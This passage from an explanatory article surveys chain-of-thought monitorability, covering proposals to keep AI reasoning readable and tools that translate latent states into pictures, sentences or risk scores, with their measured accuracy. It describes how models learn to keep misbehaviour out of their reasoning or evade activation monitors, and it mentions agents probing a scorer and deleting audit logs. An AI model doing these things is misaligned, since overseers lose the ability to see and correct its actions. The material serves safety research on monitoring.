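The dispute sharpened around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper behind much of the necessity argument, lists Korbak and Balesni as its first two authors. Understanding AI reports that the three had pressed for industry-wide commitments to keep reasoning readable, and Korbak believes this was why he lost his job. OpenAI maintains that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had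 nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In an open letter, the three argue that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.

### Keeping the reasoning readable, and the cost

Taken literally, the letter's rule would stop much more than looping. If lower perplexity makes models better at silent reasoning, developers would also have to forgo ordinary pretraining improvements or find some way to make up for the loss. The proposals below differ mainly in how much progress developers would have to give up.

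Publishing test results is the least demanding option. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators. Two measure how natural and how faithful the text is. The other two measure how much misbehaviour the monitor detects and how much better it does with the reasoning than without it. The paper also recommends that developers give outside evaluators access to chains of thought. Running the tests costs little compared with training a frontier model, and results from several companies would show whether a decline in monitorability was limited to one of them. However, disclosure only protects people if a bad result changes what the company does next, and OpenAI published results for Astra but released the model anyway.

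A safety case is meant to create that link. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the developer must make it before proceeding. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also keeps frontier training off the live internet and uses several layers of protection, so that safety need not depend on monitoring alone.

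The weak point is who judges the argument, since OpenAI's reviews may go to its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A company under commercial pressure could accept a weaker case for monitoring, arguing that its other protections are strong, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was reasonable. Pachocki himself proposes mandatory safety bars that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce.

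Limits on opaque designs go further, because they would rule out some models before anyone trained them. A January 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws on Korbak and colleagues and recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning. This preference would no longer apply once tools for reading a network's internals offered similar insight. The brief's example is a developer that turns down a small capability gain because it would make the reasoning much less legible. But the brief qualifies the recommendation with "all else equal" and treats monitorability as one consideration among many, so a company that adopted a little looping for a large saving could argue that it had followed the advice.

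A numerical cap on opaque serial depth would be harder to dispute. Developers can calculate a bound on that depth before training, and an auditor with access to the design could check the result without publishing the architecture. The effect on developers would depend on the level of the cap. A cap near today's depth would still permit small loops but exclude continuous thoughts of any length. Developers would lose the memory savings from heavier looping and any abilities that longer silent reasoning might bring. They would keep the gains from pretraining, so a cap would slow the decline in monitorability without stopping it.

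Developers can also choose a more readable way to get the same performance. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger model that wrote less. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power and takes longer to answer. Those drawbacks would matter to a company that handles millions of requests a day, but a company that uses an agent to change production servers might accept them. Reading the text also takes computing power, and OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's external tool use has a "significant compute cost".

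Training might restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Suppose a reader who knows only the task thinks the agent is equally likely to delete the logs or clear the cache, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning makes one option 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text has supplied about 0.53 bits. The method needs no labels for bad behaviour, and because it needs no monitor either, it avoids rewarding the model for fooling a particular one.

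Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models that had been deliberately trained to reason in less monitorable ways, for instance by compressing their reasoning or getting past a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The extra stage also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was intact. These results are encouraging, but they come from test models, and a developer would still have to check whether they hold for a frontier model after months of other training.

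A high reward also doesn't guarantee that a monitor can see what the agent expects to happen. "I'll go with the logs" lets a reader predict the exact command, so it would earn a high score even though it leaves out the audit records. Developers could reward mentions of consequences directly, but that would mean grading the content of the reasoning, and the model might learn to write whatever consequences earn the reward.

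In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI, because systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability. Pachocki accepts a milder version, since he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress. He doesn't think the written chain of thought can provide that confidence alone, and he hopes to combine it with monitors that read the network's activations directly. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues likewise recommend investing in such techniques now as a fallback. A monitor would have to rely on these techniques for the parts of a plan that no longer appear in the text.

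## Turning latent predictions back into something readable

Many robots and game-playing programs plan in latent states by design, so a monitor can read their forecasts only if a tool converts them first. Researchers have converted latent states into images, sentences and risk scores. Each conversion can introduce errors, even when the original forecast was correct.

### Drawing imagined states

Dreamer is a family of systems that learn behaviour from latent rollouts. Leaving aside its memory of earlier steps, its world model has three parts:

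z(t) = encoder(o(t))

ẑ(t+1) = dynamics(z(t), a(t))

ô(t+1) = decoder(ẑ(t+1))

Here o(t) is the observation, usually an image, and z(t) is the latent state. Training pushes the latent state to hold enough information for the decoder to reconstruct the observation and for the dynamics model to predict the next latent state. Anyone with the decoder can therefore draw an imagined future frame by frame.

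Dreamer, however, trains its policy on imagined rollouts, so the finished policy may act without using the world model to predict ahead. An image decoded just before an action shows a prediction that may have played no part in the policy's choice.

MuZero does plan at the moment of acting, but its training gives nobody a picture. It learned to play board games and Atari video games without a simulator of their rules, using three networks:

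s = h(o), which turns an observation into a latent state

r, s′ = g(s, a), which predicts the reward and the next latent state after action a

p, v = f(s), which suggests moves (p) and estimates how well the game will go (v)

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations. It applies g to step along each branch and f to evaluate where the branch leads. During training, developers compare its predictions over K imagined steps with what happened in recorded games:

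loss = Σ over k of (policy error + value error + reward error)

The only other term in the loss is a standard penalty on large weights. No term compares a latent state with the board or the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a model value-equivalent, because it preserves what the agent needs for good decisions and may drop everything else. An agent can choose well using a model that redraws pixels poorly, and visual accuracy doesn't prevent bad choices if the model misses something that affects the reward.

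*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) shows that MuZero's latent space strongly warped the true map of positions and speeds in MountainCar, a task about getting a weak car up a hill. MuZero placed states close together when the car could easily get from one to the other, and these states also tended to have similar values.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with an added decoder that turns its latent states into images. They used two board games (9×9 Go and Gomoku, or five-in-a-row) and three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong). The decoder had little overall effect on playing strength, but training it changes the latent states by pushing them to keep visual detail that an ordinary MuZero isn't trained to keep. The images therefore probably make ordinary MuZero look more readable than it is.

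In the board games, the drawings stayed accurate for a few imagined steps and were blurry by step 20. The Atari drawings were worse from the start and deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects. Training had covered rollouts of only five steps, and beyond that, the Atari drawings drifted well away from the real screens. The drawings were also worse for positions from early in training, which no longer came up in the final network's own games. A monitor relying on such drawings would have the same problem in unfamiliar situations, where accuracy matters most.

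MuZero still played well with these flawed forecasts. Its search averages the values of many imagined states, which partly cancelled out the errors in Go. But averaging had limits, and the agent played worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman when it ran thousands of simulations per move.

### What a clear picture can omit

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The decoder's drawings left out the ball even at step 0, before MuZero had predicted any future states. Yet this agent averaged 359 points, close to the 383 of the version without a decoder. It could hardly have scored that well without tracking the ball, so the latent state very probably held the ball's position, but the decoder failed to draw it. One likely reason is that the ball fills only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

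The deeper reason is that the decoder and the policy are separate readers of the same state:

state → f → move

state → decoder → picture

MuZero does not use the decoded image to choose a move, so information can affect the move without appearing in the image, and the image can include details that have no effect on the move. For example, in one branch of a Gomoku search tree in the study, the search continued after Black had won and let White complete a row of five as well. The image decoded from that impossible state was blurry, but the network's value for the state still correctly indicated a win for Black.

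The sharpness of a decoded picture is little help in judging its accuracy, because a decoder learns what screens usually look like and may fill in a typical one. Wang and colleagues warn that a realistic-looking future can hide causal and physical errors. Even an accurate picture leaves out facts that aren't visible on the screen. On the server from the earlier sections, a perfect picture of the file manager after the deletion would show that the log directory was gone, but not that it had held the only copy of the audit records.

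A reviewer can compare the drawing with the real screen once the agent has acted. This tests the forecast and the decoder together, so a mismatch doesn't show which of them failed. The comparison also can't establish whether the agent used what the drawing shows. Testing that would take an intervention like those Bush and colleagues made on their Sokoban agent.

### Describing an imagined outcome in words

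Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, translate latent rollouts into sentences and then use the sentences to choose an action. Their system, FOREWARN, controls a robot arm that picks up a cup, a bag of crisps or a fork:

1. A policy trained on human demonstrations proposes 100 action plans, and software groups them into six distinct options.
2. A Dreamer world model predicts 64 future latent states for each option.
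3. An added layer converts 16 of those states into input for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that handles both images and text. The model describes the outcome, for example that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
4. The same model reads the user's instruction and the six descriptions and picks an option for the robot to carry out.

A language model can't interpret a world model's vectors without training. Wu and colleagues wrote about 300 descriptions per task of what the robot had done in recorded runs, and trained the language model to produce them from the predicted latent states. They then compared its descriptions of runs left out of training with the true outcomes.

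| What the describing model received | Cup: correct | Bag: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent states (FOREWARN) | 87% | 75% |
| Latent states computed from what really happened | 92% | 77% |
| Real camera images, described by GPT-4o | 61% | 43% |
| Images decoded from the predicted states, described by GPT-4o | 36% | 33% |
| The current image and the planned movements as text | 37% | 36% |

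Replacing the predicted states with ones computed from the real outcome improved the descriptions by only 5 and 2 percentage points, so most of FOREWARN's errors came from putting the states into words rather than from the forecast. Wu and colleagues trained their own model for this task but used GPT-4o without extra training, so the poor results with images don't show that vectors are easier to describe than pictures.

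The next table shows how often the robot completed the task the way the user wanted, in 20 trials per setting. The figures are for the cup, the bag and the fork, in that order.

| Method | Familiar instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 30% / 20% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% / 70% / 70% | 80% / 70% / 60% |
| Classifier that labels the same latent states as success or failure | 80% / 70% / 70% | 0% / 10% / 20% |

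With familiar instructions, the classifier did as well as FOREWARN without generating any text. The researchers then changed what counted as success, for example by telling the robot that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so it should now hold the rim. The classifier had learned to favour the handle and failed every time, while FOREWARN succeeded in 80% of trials. Its description of where the gripper would close was still true, and the language model could evaluate that description against the new instruction. Twenty trials are too few for precise percentages, but the difference is large.

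This is a strong argument for translating forecasts into words, since a monitor may also have to apply a rule that nobody anticipated during training. Another advantage over a decoded picture is that FOREWARN's language model bases its choice on the descriptions, so a person who reads them sees the information that went into it. The whole process takes 3.7 seconds, including 1.3 seconds for the descriptions.

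The descriptions are still wrong about one time in five. If errors were independent, all six would be correct in only about 30% of decisions (0.82^6 ≈ 0.30), though one mistake wouldn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. What they cover also depends on the descriptions people wrote for training, which were mostly about how the gripper touches things. A similar translator for the server might reliably output "deletes a 40 GB directory" and never mention the loss of audit records, because its training data included no descriptions of such a loss.

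### Reading a language model's latent reasoning

A language model that reasons in vectors, like Coconut in the previous section, has no camera image to reconstruct, and its vectors may not correspond to words. Researchers have three main ways to read them.

The logit lens needs no training. A language model's last step multiplies a vector by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector z from the middle of the reasoning:

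token scores = U · z

It then lists the highest-scoring tokens, a handful of word fragments, numbers and symbols that may or may not suggest a step of reasoning.

An auxiliary decoder is a second model that learns to write out the step a vector has replaced. It produces whole equations or sentences, but developers need written examples to train it. An activation probe estimates the probability of one property that developers choose in advance, without describing the reasoning.

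*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared these tools with reading an ordinary chain of thought. The study used four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. One answered immediately and another wrote its reasoning first. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, replaced the written steps with six vectors. CODI learns to match the internal state that a version reasoning in writing has just before it answers. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that must recover each written step from the corresponding vector.

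The models answered school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. The monitor had to work out whether the model had relied on this hint. As in the earlier hint tests, relying on a hint meant switching to the suggested answer. The hints were always correct. If they had been wrong, a monitor could usually have spotted reliance just by seeing the model repeat the wrong answer.

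The latent models were initially bad at using hints. CODI's accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four models to exploit hints, and tested versions that exploited them to different degrees.

The researchers evaluated monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows average AUROC on the kinds of question used to train the monitors and on two new sets of questions. The values for the familiar kinds are calculated from the changes the paper reports, so rounding may shift them by 0.01.

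| Model and what the monitor reads | Mathematics | Everyday knowledge | New mathematics | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning: text, untrained monitor | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning: text, trained monitor | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI: answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| CODI: logit lens | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
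| CODI: probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: answer only | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT: logit lens | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT: auxiliary decoder | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT: probe | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning: answer only | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The monitors in the "answer only" rows also saw the question and the hint, so they could do fairly well without any reasoning to read, perhaps by learning which questions the model could not solve alone. In mathematics, the logit lens raised the score from 0.81 to 0.89, most of the way to the 0.92 scored by a monitor that read written reasoning. On everyday knowledge, neither translation tool raised the score much above the answer-only level.

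The written reasoning was also much more useful in mathematics than on everyday questions. When a model relied on a hint in mathematics, its last calculation contradicted its answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. In one case it calculated that 90 / 7.5 = 12 and then answered 13. The difference was smaller on everyday questions, because a model can write a plausible case for almost any option. There, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of cases where the model relied on a hint and 7% of the others. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hinted cases with text from unrelated questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, so it had evidently been detecting a mismatch.

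Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their results support this for the models they tested, but the comparison probably favors latent reasoning. The written chains had only about two or three short steps, whereas a frontier agent may write pages in which it weighs consequences and mentions its doubts. The model was also small and had learned to rely on one kind of hint.

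The probes in the table read activations at the answer, when the model is already committing to it, so they don't read the latent reasoning either. Ferreira and colleagues separately tested monitors that could use only the reasoning. In mathematics, reading the text mostly worked better than a probe for the written chains, while a probe worked better than the logit lens for the latent ones. For everyday knowledge, probes had some advantage, but scores were generally lower.

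Someone also has to choose in advance what a probe will detect. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned from the agents' writing that most of the agents aimed to understand the scorer, which a probe for stolen answers would not have revealed.

### Fluent translations of nothing

The auxiliary decoder performed poorly even though its output was the easiest to read. One everyday question asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, and the user suggested Fort Knox. The decoder translated all six vectors of the model's reasoning as slight variations of "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". It produced much the same sentences for a question about where to buy fish.

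In mathematics, its output was better but often repetitive. For a problem about the price of ice cream and milk, it wrote 2 × 2 = 4, then 4 × 0.5 = 2 five times. These equations are correct, but they don't explain the model's answer of 6.

The decoder had learned to write text that looks like reasoning steps, and it kept doing so when the vectors contained little information to decode. There may have been no reasoning to translate, since Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing the latent vectors does not reduce accuracy on this kind of question. A bad translation can therefore mean either that the decoder failed or that the vectors did not help the model answer.

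The comparison left out newer tools that train a language model to describe activations in free-form text, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. These tools can be used on ordinary language models as well as ones built to reason in vectors. They may be more accurate, but their more fluent text could also make an empty translation harder to spot than the one about holidays.

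### Scoring risk without words

A guardrail can stop an action without putting its prediction into words. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts in latent space and outputs only risk scores. A frozen language model turns each observation and proposed action into a vector. A small recurrent network, which updates a running summary at every step, then predicts the latent state that would follow the action. From that predicted state, one component estimates the risk that the action causes immediate harm, and another estimates the risk that the run is heading towards harm.

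To train the second score, Lin and colleagues gave steps shortly before a harmful one a partial risk label, which shrinks with distance:

label = exp(−(steps until the harm − 1) / ρ)

The constant ρ controls how quickly it shrinks. During a run, DreamGuard smooths this score in two ways and combines the results with the immediate risk. Without the calibrated weights the system applies, the rule is

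combined risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.66, so several weak signs can add up to a warning. The system blocks an action if the immediate risk is high and holds it if the combined risk is high.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and used the same thresholds on three others. The table compares DreamGuard with SafePred, the text-based guardrail from an earlier section.

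| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: safe runs flagged | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard caught far more unsafe runs on every benchmark, but it also raised many more false alarms on two of them. Its best result comes from the benchmark it was trained on, where the percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. It stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs on that benchmark, compared with 34.8% on ASSE-Security, which mostly tests immediate hazards.

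Its speed is less open to doubt. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred takes more than ten seconds because a language model has to write out the forecast. The latent forecast also seems to improve detection. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead of the predicted one on ASSE-Security, the false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4% and the monitor caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

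*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes TACIT, a monitor that reads a language model's activations directly instead of using a forecast. TACIT passes the complete record of an agent's run through a frozen model. In its simplest form, it then applies a linear probe to one layer and converts the score into a risk between 0 and 1.

They had good reason to avoid the model's written verdict. They tested pairs of records with identical messages and actions that differed only in the description of the tool the agent used, which made one of the two uses unsafe. Existing guard models, which write "safe" or "unsafe", did no better than chance at telling the two apart, but a simple readout of the same models' activations ranked the pairs correctly up to 94% of the time. When the researchers instead changed the description of a tool the agent never used, the readout fell to near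 chance, as it should. A monitor's written verdict can therefore omit information that its activations contain, just as an agent's written reasoning can.

Jiao and Anderson measured accuracy by macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and gives safe and unsafe runs equal weight. Across six benchmarks, TACIT scored 80.7 in its simplest form and 86.2 in its best, compared with 62.3 for the strongest existing guard. Most of this lead came from training on other examples from the same benchmarks. When the researchers excluded the benchmark being tested from training, TACIT's best version scored 65.7 and the guard 61.1. The simplest version scored 62.6 on one underlying model and 58.3 on another.

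TACIT also takes little compute. The simplest version has 5,121 trainable parameters and trains in 0.36 hours, while retraining the whole model takes 2.11 hours. It classifies a record in 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 and 215 for two guard models of the same size that generate their verdicts as text. However, it classifies finished runs. To stop a deletion, it would have to work on an unfinished record that ends with the proposed command, and Jiao and Anderson did not test this.

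These scores, like SafePred's written forecasts, come from outside the agent. DreamGuard makes its own forecast, and TACIT uses the activations of a separate model, so neither can show whether the agent foresaw the loss of the audit records. A monitor needs access to the agent's own activations to show that, and OpenAI's probes have this access.

### Checking what a tool reports

These tools give a reviewer very different things to work with.

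| Tool | What the reviewer gets | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder (Dreamer, MuZero) | A picture of an imagined state | Compare it with the real screen afterwards | Whether the policy used what the picture shows |
| FOREWARN | A sentence about each option | Compare it with a person's description of the outcome | Whether it omits a consequence nobody labelled |
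| Logit lens | A list of likely tokens | Compare it with intermediate results that the task requires | What the tokens mean together |
| Auxiliary decoder | Written reasoning steps | Check that they change with the problem and help predict the answer | Whether the vectors contained those steps |
| Probe, DreamGuard or TACIT | A risk score | Count misses and false alarms on labelled cases | What the risk is, and whether the score holds for new kinds of harm |

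A score is the easiest to test because evaluators can count how often it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. It is also the least useful for deciding what to do next. If DreamGuard gave the log deletion a risk of 0.7, the reviewer would not know whether the score reflected a missing backup, a permission problem or a harmless resemblance to some training example. A sentence gives the reviewer something to investigate, but it is harder to verify.

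Suppose a translator reads the agent's activations and reports:

> The agent expects the nightly backup to preserve the audit records.

The reviewer checks and finds that the backup stopped in March. The statement about the backup is false, but the translation may be accurate, because the agent may have held this mistaken belief. Or the agent may have had no expectation about backups, and the translator may have added one because its training examples often mentioned them. Checking the server can't show which happened. The reviewer can stop the deletion either way, but someone trying to learn whether the agent is careless or dishonest needs to know which.

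Researchers could test a translator by giving the agent two tasks that differ only in whether a file mentions a working backup, and checking whether the translation changes. They could also compare the translator with a model that reads only the task and guesses what the agent is thinking. If the guesses are just as good, the translation adds nothing, as with the auxiliary decoder on everyday questions. Finally, they could alter the activations until the translation no longer mentions a backup. If the agent still deletes the logs just as readily, the reported belief probably wasn't its reason for deleting them.

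These tests can stop being valid if developers train the agent to satisfy the translator. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which models learned to evade monitors of their activations, much as models trained against a chain-of-thought monitor learned to keep misbehaviour out of the text. The translator would then keep producing clear sentences while the agent encoded its real expectations in activations that the translator reads badly. Developers who rely on a translator would need to keep it out of the training reward and repeat the tests on each new version of the agent.
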